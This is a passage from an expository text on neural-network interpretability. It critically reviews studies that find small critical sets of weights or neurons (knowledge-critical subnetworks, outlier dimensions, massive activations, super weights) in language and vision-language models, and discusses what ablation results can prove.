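Nobody decides in advance where an ordinary language model stores a fact. Bayazit and colleagues searched GPT-2 for what they call knowledge-critical subnetworks, small sets of weights or neurons that the model needs for a particular group of facts and for little else. In a typical fact, "A chart is a map", the model has to supply the last word. Each group taken from WordNet has 11 to 19 facts.

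Let $S$ be the set to remove, $f(x)$ the intact model's probabilities for the next token, and $f_{-S}(x)$ its probabilities without $S$. The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms.

- Suppression: $D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, f_{-S}(x)\big)$ on the target facts, where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This term is lowest when the model has no idea how the sentence ends.
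- Maintenance of other facts: $D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f_{-S}(x)\big)$ on thousands of facts outside the target group.
- Maintenance of language: the same expression on ordinary text from Wikipedia.
- Sparsity: the average probability that a weight belongs to $S$, which keeps the set small.

The suppression term has a weight of 1.5, and each maintenance term has a weight of 1. The sparsity term's weight starts at 2 and rises to 3 in the second half of training.

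A weight is either in $S$ or not, and gradient descent can't train a yes-or-no choice directly. So each weight has a trainable number, which a sigmoid function and random noise turn into a score between 0 and 1. Training removes a weight if its score is above 0.5, but computes the gradient as if the score had not been rounded. Every weight starts with a probability of 0.45, so $S$ is empty at first. For the smallest GPT-2 model, training takes 40,000 steps.

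The search covers only the upper half of the layers. When Bayazit and colleagues searched all layers, removing the set raised perplexity on other facts by 11.8, compared with 0.4 when they searched only the upper half. A likely reason is that the lower layers handle basic features of language that all facts require.

They tested four sizes of GPT-2 on the same three groups of facts. The shares in the table are fractions of the weights the search could remove, and "random" means random weights with the same share removed from each component of the model.

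| Model | Weights removed | Intact perplexity, target facts | Rise, target facts (random) | Rise, other facts (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 117 million weights | 1.2% | 168 | 379 (24) | 0.7 (17.0) |
| Medium, 345 million | 3.6% | 97 | 256 (32) | 2.5 (9.2) |
| Large, 774 million | 1.8% | 101 | 5,780 (7) | 3.2 (2.9) |
| XL, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 75 | 537 (2) | 3.2 (0.1) |

In every model, removing the chosen weights hurt performance on the target facts far more than removing random weights did. It raised perplexity on ordinary text by less than 1. The effect was most specific to the target facts in the small model. In the largest model, removing the chosen weights also raised perplexity on other facts by about a tenth, whereas removing random weights barely changed it.

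Results varied widely between searches, which the averages don't show. One of the two searches on facts about communication in GPT-2 medium failed completely, and removing the set it found slightly lowered perplexity on those facts. In GPT-2 large, removing the sets found for another group of facts raised perplexity by 3,042 in one search and 23,685 in the other. The method can find highly damaging sets, but a single search doesn't reliably show how damaging the best set would be.

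Removing the chosen weights from the small model also raised perplexity on the target facts when the relation was phrased in 20 ways not used in training, by 492 to 916 depending on the group. Bayazit and colleagues then trained the damaged model to answer multiple-choice questions that depend on facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy was close to guessing, 14.4 points lower than with the intact model. With random weights removed instead, it was 3.2 points lower. When they trained all the weights, the deficit from removing the chosen weights shrank to 3.6 points, so the model could relearn much of what it had lost or find another way to use what remained.

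Bayazit and colleagues also combined the very different sets of weights found with three random seeds. Removing every weight that appeared in at least one set raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with an average of 379 for a single set, but it also raised perplexity on other facts by 45. Removing only the weights common to all three sets raised perplexity on the target facts by just 8. These shared weights aren't critical by themselves, so it would be a mistake to keep only the weights that every search finds.

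### When a set that expresses a fact is also critical

Bayazit and colleagues compared the two kinds of objective directly. In an alternative search, they looked for a small set of weights that could express the target facts by itself, without considering the effect of removing it from the model. This resembles the search for a preserving set, but it rewards correct answers instead of agreement with the intact model. They then removed the set and measured the damage, averaging the results over three groups of facts in the smallest GPT-2.

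| Objective | Weights removed | Rise, target facts | Rise, other facts | Rise, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express the facts | 0.2% | 154.0 | 83.5 | 4.0 |
| Damage the facts, protect the rest | 1.4% | 378.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Both | 4.3% | 909.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Suppressing a set of weights chosen only for expressing the facts was damaging, and it did more harm relative to the set's size than suppressing the set chosen for damage. But much of the harm was to the model's handling of other facts. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the weights encode abilities needed for facts of any kind. They also warn that some of these weights may be able to compute the right answer in isolation without being responsible for it in the full model. Khakzar and colleagues raised a similar objection about image networks.

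Other studies have found that removing sets chosen for what they can do alone also harms performance. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looked for small parts of language models that predict the next token from the current one alone. Removing these parts hurt performance about as much as removing a slightly larger set chosen to best preserve the model's overall performance. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) trained models on an artificial language before natural language, and selected the half of the attention heads that worked best on the artificial one. After training on natural language, this half outperformed both the other half and random selections of heads. The poor performance of the other half suggests that the model needs the chosen heads. Showing that they are unusually critical would also require the other half to do worse than the random selections.

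Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, combined both requirements in one search. They extended Bayazit and colleagues' method to MLP neurons and attention heads in OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 language models with 7 to 27 billion weights. For each fact and each way of asking about it, they looked for a set of these components that met three conditions.

- Removing the set lowers the probability of the correct answer to the level of guessing.
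- The set restores the answer when the question no longer names its subject. For example, they replace "France" with placeholder letters and give the selected units the activations they had for the original question.
- Neither intervention has much effect on other facts, or on the same fact when the question has a different form.

For facts about official languages in the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, removing the sets lowered accuracy on the intended questions by 29% to 89%, depending on the form of the question. Accuracy on the same fact in other forms, and on other facts in the same form, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. These results are for wordings that were not used to find the sets.

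Elhelo and colleagues caution that a set can be sufficient in this sense without containing the whole fact. The other units still process the question without its subject, and they may contribute in ways the search doesn't detect. A set that truly preserved the prediction would have to work with everything else suppressed, which is much harder.

A set can be critical when the model answers immediately but less so when it reasons first. For facts about landmarks in the 9-billion-weight Gemma-2, removing the sets lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered at once, but only by 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning. Removing the sets for other forms of the question did more harm when the model reasoned than when it answered at once. The model apparently has several routes to the same fact and can use more of them when it reasons.

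### Both objectives on the three-channel network

The three-channel network outputs "present" if $\min(1, c_1 + c_2) + c_3 \geq 1.5$, so detection requires $c_3$ and at least one of the duplicates $c_1$ and $c_2$. To include specificity, suppose $c_3$ also responds to a second object. The network recognises this object if $c_3 + c_4 \geq 1.5$, where $c_4$ is a new channel that responds only to the second object. The table shows which channels each objective selects for the first object, and how many points of accuracy the network loses on each object when those channels are suppressed.

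| Objective | Selected channels | Loss, first object | Loss, second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest preserving set | $\{c_1, c_3\}$ or $\{c_2, c_3\}$ | 50 | 50 |
| Gates that start at 1 | $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$ | 50 | 50 |
| Highest contribution | $\{c_3\}$ | 50 | 50 |
| Smallest damaging set | $\{c_3\}$ | 50 | 50 |
| Damage with maintenance | $\{c_1, c_2\}$ | 50 | 0 |

If training preserves the value of the sum, the gates keep both duplicates. The penalty lowers the gates of $c_1$ and $c_2$ together until their values add up to 1, and both stay at about 0.5. Integrated gradients, applied to the same sum, assign a contribution of 1 to $c_3$ and 0.5 to each duplicate.

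Every preserving set for the first object contains $c_3$, so suppressing any such set also ruins recognition of the second object. Something similar could explain why the weights that Bayazit and colleagues chose for expressing certain facts were also needed for others. The maintenance term rules out $c_3$ and leaves only the two duplicates, which are the channels specific to the first object.

The pair of duplicates would be difficult to find by gradient descent, however, because the gradient for each duplicate is zero when both are at full strength. An exhaustive search would find the pair. The duality that Hadad and colleagues proved would also find it, but only if every preserving set is known, because one can't tell from $\{c_1, c_3\}$ alone that $c_2$ can replace $c_1$.

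In this network, suppressing a preserving set always harms performance, because $c_3$ has no substitute. If $c_3$ had a duplicate as well, $\{c_1, c_3\}$ would remain a preserving set for the first object, but the network could lose both channels and still recognise the object perfectly.

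## Small critical sets in large language and vision-language models

Bayazit and colleagues designed their search to leave a model's other abilities intact. Researchers who dropped that requirement have found sets of units, sometimes only three or four, without which a language model can't write a sensible sentence about anything. Since 2021 they have described such units as outlier dimensions, massive activations, super weights and critical neurons, which may largely be different names for one phenomenon. The experiments leave little doubt that setting the units to zero ruins the model's performance, but it is much less clear what the units do.

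### What counts as a neuron in these studies

The MLP described earlier has two weight matrices. Many recent language models use three, with the names gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) study LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In each layer, its gate_proj has 11,008 outputs and its down_proj has 4,096, one for each hidden dimension.

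Recent studies call each output of any such matrix a neuron. A down_proj neuron is therefore the number that one layer's MLP adds to one hidden dimension, rather than an inner MLP neuron of the kind described earlier. Suppressing it removes that contribution, but other layers still add theirs to the same dimension.

Suppressing a whole hidden dimension is a larger intervention. In a model with 32 layers, it zeroes one value in each layer's output, so a single dimension is a set of 32 units. Residual connections link these units.

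### Outlier dimensions in BERT

BERT is a family of language models that fill in missing words. Each layer ends with a normalisation step that multiplies every hidden dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outlier dimensions, whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers, though they relaxed this rule for two models. BERT-base had two outliers among its 768 dimensions.

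Setting the scaling factor and bias to zero makes the dimension's output zero. In BERT-base, doing this for both outliers in all 12 layers changes only 48 weights. The table shows the cross-entropy on Wikipedia text, and its last column gives averages over 1,000 random draws.

| Model | Dimensions zeroed | Intact | Outliers zeroed | As many random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
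| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

RoBERTa's increase corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 2,570. The random dimensions are a matched control because they run through the same layers as the outliers. Zeroing the outliers in only the first layer or only the last did little harm to BERT-base, and the damage grew as Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed them in more layers.

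They then trained BERT-base on a standard set of language tasks and zeroed the two outliers afterwards. Its score for judging how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points, and its score for judging grammaticality fell by 32.3. Zeroing random pairs of dimensions changed no score by more than 1.1 points. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, zeroing one outlier lowered the score by 0.6 points and zeroing the other lowered it by 3.4, but zeroing both lowered it by 20.8. When they zeroed the outliers before training the model on a task, its score fell by at most 2.9 points, so BERT can learn these tasks without them.

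Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found similar dimensions in larger models while trying to store the models' numbers in 8 bits. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the positions in the text. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of these extreme values, all in the same six dimensions. Zeroing a model's outlier dimensions, of which there were never more than seven, raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random dimensions.

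Almost every outlier dimension that Dettmers and colleagues found had extreme values that were either all positive or all negative. The average of such a dimension is far from zero, so zeroing it removes a large constant along with any information about the text. Neither study tried replacing the outliers with their mean, which would have removed the information but kept the constant.

### Massive activations: zero against the mean

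Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A massive activation is far larger than the other values and occurs in one hidden dimension at one token. The researchers replaced these values in the first layer where they appear and let the rest of the model run normally.

When the replacement value was zero, one model's perplexity became infinite on all three text collections, and another's rose to between 4,759 and 5,729. Average accuracy on five tasks fell to 36.75% and 37.50%. Three of the tasks have two answer choices and the other two usually have four, so guessing would score about 40%. When the replacement value was the mean, perplexity and accuracy hardly changed.

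The massive activations are therefore a critical set when replaced by zero but not when replaced by their means, like the channel in the earlier example that equals 5 on every image. The model fails without the large values but still works when they are the same for every text. In Li and Janson's terms, the collapse under zeroing comes almost entirely from spoofing.

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of roughly median size. This matches the number of values changed but not the size of the change, because zeroing a small value alters the model's state much less than zeroing an enormous one. Replacing each enormous activation with its mean is a better test, because it keeps the value enormous and removes only its variation.

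The choice of mean matters because massive activations occur at particular tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them in Llama-3-8B to the intermediate values of an MLP and finds them at the start-of-text token. In Mistral-7B, they appear at the first punctuation mark when that token is absent and move to the start when it is added. An average over all tokens would be wrong for both the first token and the others, so *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) calculates separate means for starting tokens and the rest, using texts that are not in the test.

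The effect of replacing activations with their mean also depends on where in the network it is done. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two points, with ten perplexity measurements at each, on LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models. All ten perplexities stayed between 4 and 20 at one point, but eight rose above 6,000 at the other. So replacing activations with their mean can harm a model even when the activations are nearly constant.

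### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Mengxia Yu and colleagues (2024) located a few individual weights in down_proj matrices by the activation spikes they cause, and found that removing one can ruin a model's performance. This fits the evidence that massive activations originate inside an MLP, since down_proj maps the MLP's inner values to the hidden dimensions.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. In two other models, zeroing the largest weights had no effect on any of three measures, so a large weight is not necessarily a super weight. Those two models may still have super weights, because this test chose weights by their size rather than by the spikes they cause.

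### Growing a set until the model collapses

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, used a four-step method to search 21 language models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, for the smallest set of neurons whose suppression makes each model collapse.

1. Run the model on one text of 30 tokens and record the activation $A_s$ of every neuron $s$.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the vectors that represent the tokens, and run the model again. Do this 100 times.
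3. Score each neuron by the average change in its activation:

$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \big| A_s - A_s^{(i)} \big|$$

4. Zero the neuron with the highest score, then the top two, then the top three, until perplexity on the text is at least ten times as high as in the intact model.

The score measures how far a neuron's activation moves and doesn't depend on the model's output. It favours neurons with large activations, because a value in the thousands can easily move further than a value near 1. Only step 4 takes performance into account, and it follows a fixed order, so the final set may include neurons that contribute nothing to the collapse.

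The table shows the results for nine of the models, with perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Intact perplexity | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.58 | 2.36 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
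| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Twelve of the 21 models collapsed after losing five neurons or fewer. Larger models were not consistently harder to break. Both the smallest and the largest Qwen model collapsed after losing three neurons, while the Qwen model with 32 billion weights collapsed only after losing 45. Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by a factor of about 2,200 in the model with 72 billion weights, although the abstract mentions the 72-billion model and the larger increase in the same sentence.

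Qin and colleagues say that model has over 1.1 billion neurons, which would leave only about 65 weights per neuron. In a model of this size, each output of an MLP or attention matrix depends on thousands of weights, so the true number of neurons must be far lower. The three neurons are still a tiny share of the model, but a larger one than the paper's figure of about 3 in a billion.

The threshold also affects the size of the sets. Qin and colleagues chose a tenfold increase because the search then ended for all three models they tested. With a hundredfold increase, zeroing three neurons was enough for Gemma-7B, but zeroing 1,000 was not enough for Qwen2.5-32B. Calling both results a collapse hides a large difference, since a perplexity of 101 is bad but far better than guessing among all possible tokens.

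The damaged Llama-3.3-70B had a perplexity of 3.86 million, far worse than guessing. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so giving each the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model was therefore giving high probability to wrong tokens. It answered five simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with only backslashes. Losing information can't by itself make a model worse than an even guess, so at least part of this damage must come from the false signal that the zeros send to later layers.

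Qin and colleagues also tested the three largest models on seven sets of tasks, including science questions, mathematics and programming. After suppression, every score was zero. Random guessing would score above zero on the two multiple-choice tests, so the models had evidently stopped giving answers in the required form. Some tests were very lenient. The programming test only required output that looked like code, and one set of mathematics problems only required the vocabulary of step-by-step reasoning. Failing even these tests is good evidence of a general breakdown, and it means that the suppressed neurons are not specific to any one ability.

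Most of the neurons were outputs of down_proj in the first and last few layers. Their positions did not depend on the text in step 1, as long as it had at least ten tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 16 texts in five languages all led to the same three neurons. Zeroing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B was just as damaging in two older Llama models of the same size, raising perplexity from about 4 to over 20 million.

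### Why the collapse is sudden

In two of the smaller models, each with four critical neurons, Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of neurons zeroed.

| Neurons zeroed | Combinations | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
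| 3 | 4 | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing any one neuron raises cross-entropy by at most 0.03, but zeroing the last of the four neurons after the other three raises it by about 11. The four are a minimal critical set because no smaller combination raises perplexity tenfold. Ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one alone would put all four near the bottom. Similarly, in the three-channel network, removing $c_1$ or $c_2$ alone did nothing, but removing both ruined performance.

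Redundancy fits the table better than the tightly coupled circuit that Qin and colleagues suggest, in which each neuron depends on the others. If the model needed all four neurons to work together, losing any one should break it. Instead, any one of the four is enough to keep the model working fairly well. Qin and colleagues also mention that the remaining neurons may partly compensate for the missing ones, which is closer to redundancy.

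Performance also collapses suddenly when the critical neurons are weakened together instead of removed one by one. Qin and colleagues showed this in two large models by multiplying the activations of all the critical neurons by the same factor.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
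| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Both models work almost normally with the critical neurons at half strength and fail at 30%. The paper presents the experiment as proof that zeroing is the most damaging intervention, but the results for negative factors are more informative. Reversing the sign of every critical neuron raised Llama's perplexity to only 25.8. If later layers use information from these neurons, reversing their sign should do at least as much harm as zeroing them. The model apparently depends on the values being large and much less on their sign.

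Normalisation could explain this. Llama models divide each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which does not depend on their signs. In the earlier example of a vector with entries 10, 1, 1 and 1, zeroing the 10 inflated the other entries nearly sixfold, but changing it to −10 would leave them unchanged. If the critical neurons produce massive activations, removing all of them would inflate everything else in the vector, while one remaining neuron might supply a large enough value to prevent this.

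### Are the critical neurons just massive activations?

Qin and colleagues say the neurons are not merely "scale outliers", because perplexity after zeroing them is almost the same at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. This rules out rounding errors as the cause of the collapse, but it doesn't show that the neurons have activations of ordinary size.

They also report that the model's normalisation values changed by exactly zero in every layer after suppression. This is hard to believe if the values were calculated from activations, which must change if the output does. Suppression doesn't change the learned weights in the normalisation steps, so they may have compared those by mistake.

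In another test, they removed the normalisation from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B at a time, and zeroing the critical neurons still ruined its performance, with perplexities between about 67,000 and 3.8 million. But all the other layers kept their normalisation. The results also don't include a baseline perplexity for the model with a normalisation step removed but its critical neurons intact.

Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean would be a much better test. If the model kept working, the neurons would be supplying a constant, as massive activations do. If it still collapsed, they would probably be carrying information, provided the mean was calculated separately for the first token. Qin and colleagues tried only zero and the factors in the table. They suggest a link to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. *House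 of Cards* connects these sinks to massive activations.

Their random controls are numerous but don't quite match the critical sets.

- In three models with 70 or 72 billion weights, they zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons and averaged ten draws. Perplexity rose gradually, but they don't say which parts of the model they drew from.
- In three smaller models, they zeroed 1,000 random up_proj neurons and averaged 100 draws. Perplexity rose to 20.5, 24.7 and 112.8. The last figure, for Llama-3.2-1B, has a standard deviation of 191, so a few draws must have done far more harm than the rest.
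- They did the same with 1,000 random attention neurons, and no average was above 28.4.
- The perplexities they give for random gate_proj neurons are identical to those in another table for the highest-scoring neurons, so these can't serve as a control.

None of these draws takes the same number of down_proj neurons from the same layers as the critical set. Such neurons write directly to the hidden dimensions, so they might be more sensitive than others. This is unlikely to explain the collapse, because Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing two or three random dimensions throughout a model had almost no effect. But their models were older and much smaller, and testing a few matched sets in the new ones would take little compute.

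The claim that collapse occurs only in down_proj is weaker. Zeroing the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the other two MLP matrices raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B. Both increases are more than tenfold, so they count as collapses by the study's threshold. However, these collapses required zeroing many more neurons, and the perplexities were far lower than those after zeroing four neurons in down_proj.

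### Vision-language models

Lu and colleagues looked for critical neurons in two models that combine a language model with a vision encoder, the part that processes the image. Both models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, have about 7 billion weights. The score for a neuron with activation $a$ is

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}(x_i) \right|^{\alpha} \, |a(x_i)|$$

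where $L$ is the loss and $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are images with the request "Describe the object in this image". With $\alpha = 1$, this is the average size of the Taylor score. With $\alpha = 0$, the gradient drops out and only the size of the activation counts.

They ranked the neurons using 300 images from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cars and trains. They then suppressed more and more of the top-ranked neurons while testing on 100 other images per category. A second measure, the CLIP score, rates how well the generated description matches the image. They counted a model as collapsed when its CLIP score was at most 22 and its perplexity had risen at least tenfold since the previous step.

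| Language-model neurons suppressed | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| gate_proj | 5 in every category | 1,200 (cars) to 10,600 (trains) |
| down_proj | 4 in every category | 1,000 (cars, tables) to 14,400 (trains) |

LLaVA's critical neurons were the same for all ten categories. Four of them are in down_proj, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, with layers numbered from 0 to 31. Suppressing those four raised perplexity on pictures of cars from 2.26 to about 15,300. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in models without vision, with a few critical down_proj neurons near the beginning and end.

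Lu and colleagues describe the collapse as happening in two stages. In LLaVA, suppressing the first four gate_proj neurons lowered the CLIP score on images of cars from 31 to 21 but left perplexity about the same. Suppressing a fifth raised perplexity to 8,560, from 2.26 in the intact model, and LLaVA then produced only end-of-sentence tokens. In InstructBLIP, suppressing the first 1,100 neurons lowered the CLIP score from 30 to 20 and raised perplexity modestly, and the collapse came at 1,200.

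They compare the first stage to expressive aphasia, in which people understand language but struggle to produce it. The CLIP scores and garbled words show that the descriptions became worse, but stable perplexity is weak evidence that the models still understood the images, because no separate test measured comprehension. The second stage is sudden partly by definition, because a model counts as collapsed only if its perplexity rises tenfold in a single step. A model that declined just as far in small steps would not count.

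Lu and colleagues ranked the two models' neurons differently, so the gap between 5 and 1,200 neurons may not mean that InstructBLIP is far more robust. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by size alone ($\alpha = 0$) but multiplied size by the gradient for InstructBLIP ($\alpha = 1$). Ranking by size alone works very well for finding massive activations. Multiplying by the gradient can hide them, because the gradient may be close to zero when a value is so large that small changes to it make no difference, or when other neurons could replace it. InstructBLIP might therefore have a set of four or five critical neurons that its ranking missed. Running both rankings on both models would show whether it does.

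InstructBLIP's sets also aren't always small. If its language model has 32 layers, as LLaVA's does, it has 131,072 down_proj neurons, and a set of 14,400 is 11% of them. Removing about 10% of the filters at random broke Inception-v3, so a set this large needs a matched random control before it counts as unusually critical.

Suppressing neurons in the parts that handle images made the descriptions stop matching the pictures, but raised perplexity no more than about fivefold. In LLaVA, this took 17–30% of the neurons in the vision encoder or 61–97% of those in the projector, which passes the encoder's output to the language model. In InstructBLIP, it took only 30 to 150 of the 9,216 neurons in the Q-Former, its counterpart to the projector. These sets come closer to being critical for one ability, describing the image, because the model can still produce fluent text without them. They are also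 much smaller than the sets that collapsed InstructBLIP's language model.

Lu and colleagues used random suppression as a control but report the results only in footnotes. Repeatedly suppressing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect in both models, including when the neurons came from down_proj. Lu and colleagues give no figures and don't say whether the random neurons matched the critical ones layer by layer. They also don't say what value replaced a suppressed neuron's, and they report no comparison with replacement by the mean, which for LLaVA would involve only four neurons.

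## What a performance drop proves

Suppose that suppressing a small set of channels leaves a network unable to recognise dogs. If we conclude from this that those channels are where the network recognises dogs, our argument has four premises.

1. Suppression removes only what the set contributes.
2. The drop reflects the loss of the behaviour in question and not general damage.
3. No other set of that size would do the same.
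4. The remaining units do not compensate.

Therefore, the set is where the network computes the behaviour.

Each premise is false in at least some networks. But researchers can test most of the premises for a particular set of channels, and sometimes the evidence is good.

### When suppression disturbs the other units

The first premise depends heavily on the replacement value. If a channel's output is constant, replacing it with zero can make the channel look critical, while replacing it with its mean can make the channel look useless. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that normalisation causes problems with any replacement value. They suppressed single attention heads and compared the result with each head's direct effect, which is the amount the head's output adds to the logit of the correct next token, excluding its effects through later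 layers.

If suppressing a head makes the residual stream smaller, normalisation amplifies everything that is left. Let $z$ be the original logit of the correct token, $\Delta d$ the change in the head's direct effect, and $\rho$ the stream's old size divided by its new size. If no later head or MLP can react to the suppression, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = (\rho - 1)\,z + \rho\,\Delta d.$$

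Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and the stream shrinks by about 2%, so that $\rho = 1.02$. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Suppressing the head shrank the residual stream on 91% of these tokens when its output was replaced with resampled values, on 99% when it was replaced with the mean, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token, so the change in performance alone would have made the head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero or keeping the normalisation factor at its original value during the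 suppression.

Restoring a suppressed set can also support the first premise, but only if something else stays damaged. Switching the set back on in an otherwise intact network returns the network to its old state, whatever the set does. Elhelo and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they hid the subject of a question and then restored only the selected units. Most of the lost accuracy came back, so the sets supply something the answer depends on, and the earlier drop probably wasn't caused only by disturbing the network.

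### A transistor that only one game needs

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall).

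| Effect of removing the transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

Four fifths of the harmful transistor removals stopped all three games, so most of the damage was general. Someone who had tested only Donkey Kong would have correctly counted those transistors as necessary for that game, but might have wrongly concluded that they were specific to it.

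The transistors whose removal stopped only one game are more troubling for the argument, because the damage appears specific. Jonas and Kording nevertheless call it "grossly misleading" to speak of a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. One game may need an operation while starting up that the other two don't use. A fourth game might also need it, and testing that game would then show that the transistor is not specific to the first.

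They think the experiment would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, such as addition, instead of running a game. Removing transistors might then have revealed which ones perform that operation. Recognising dogs may be more like running a game than like adding, because it can involve detecting fur, ears, eyes and typical backgrounds. A set of channels that a network needs for recognising dogs could detect any of these, and could also serve other classes that the experiment left out.

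Damage can correctly reveal what a part is specialised for without revealing how it works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a hypothetical researcher who examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. Those that fail to display video all have a damaged video card. The researcher has found the right part, but still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

### Deficits that are specific

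The second premise nevertheless has good evidence in some cases. Neuroscientists locate the human brain's language network by comparing its responses to sentences with its responses to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test, called a localizer, to language models. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), suppressing the units they found significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks, while suppressing random units did not.

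A drop in language performance doesn't show that the suppressed units matter only for language. Almost every task for a language model involves reading and writing text, so a model with general damage will also do badly on language tests. A localizer could conceivably pick out a few outlier dimensions, whose removal ruins a model's performance on everything. The drop may also depend on the value that replaces the units' activations. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that setting activations to zero can lower performance by itself.

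*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) comes closer to a proper test of the second premise because it predicts which abilities should survive. It studies the units that 20 language models use for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Suppressing these units should impair performance on theory-of-mind tasks and on pragmatic tasks, which require understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, but not on basic linguistic tests. The results generally supported a causal role for these units in pragmatic tasks. However, the control consisted of the least active units. Zeroing a unit that is already close to zero changes very little, so almost any other set would look important by comparison. Random units from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

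The clearest specific deficits come from an image network. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet without labels, so it learned only to tell images apart. They used separate images to find units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier on the network's output to identify ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With all units working, the classifier's top five answers included the correct category 61.5% of the time.

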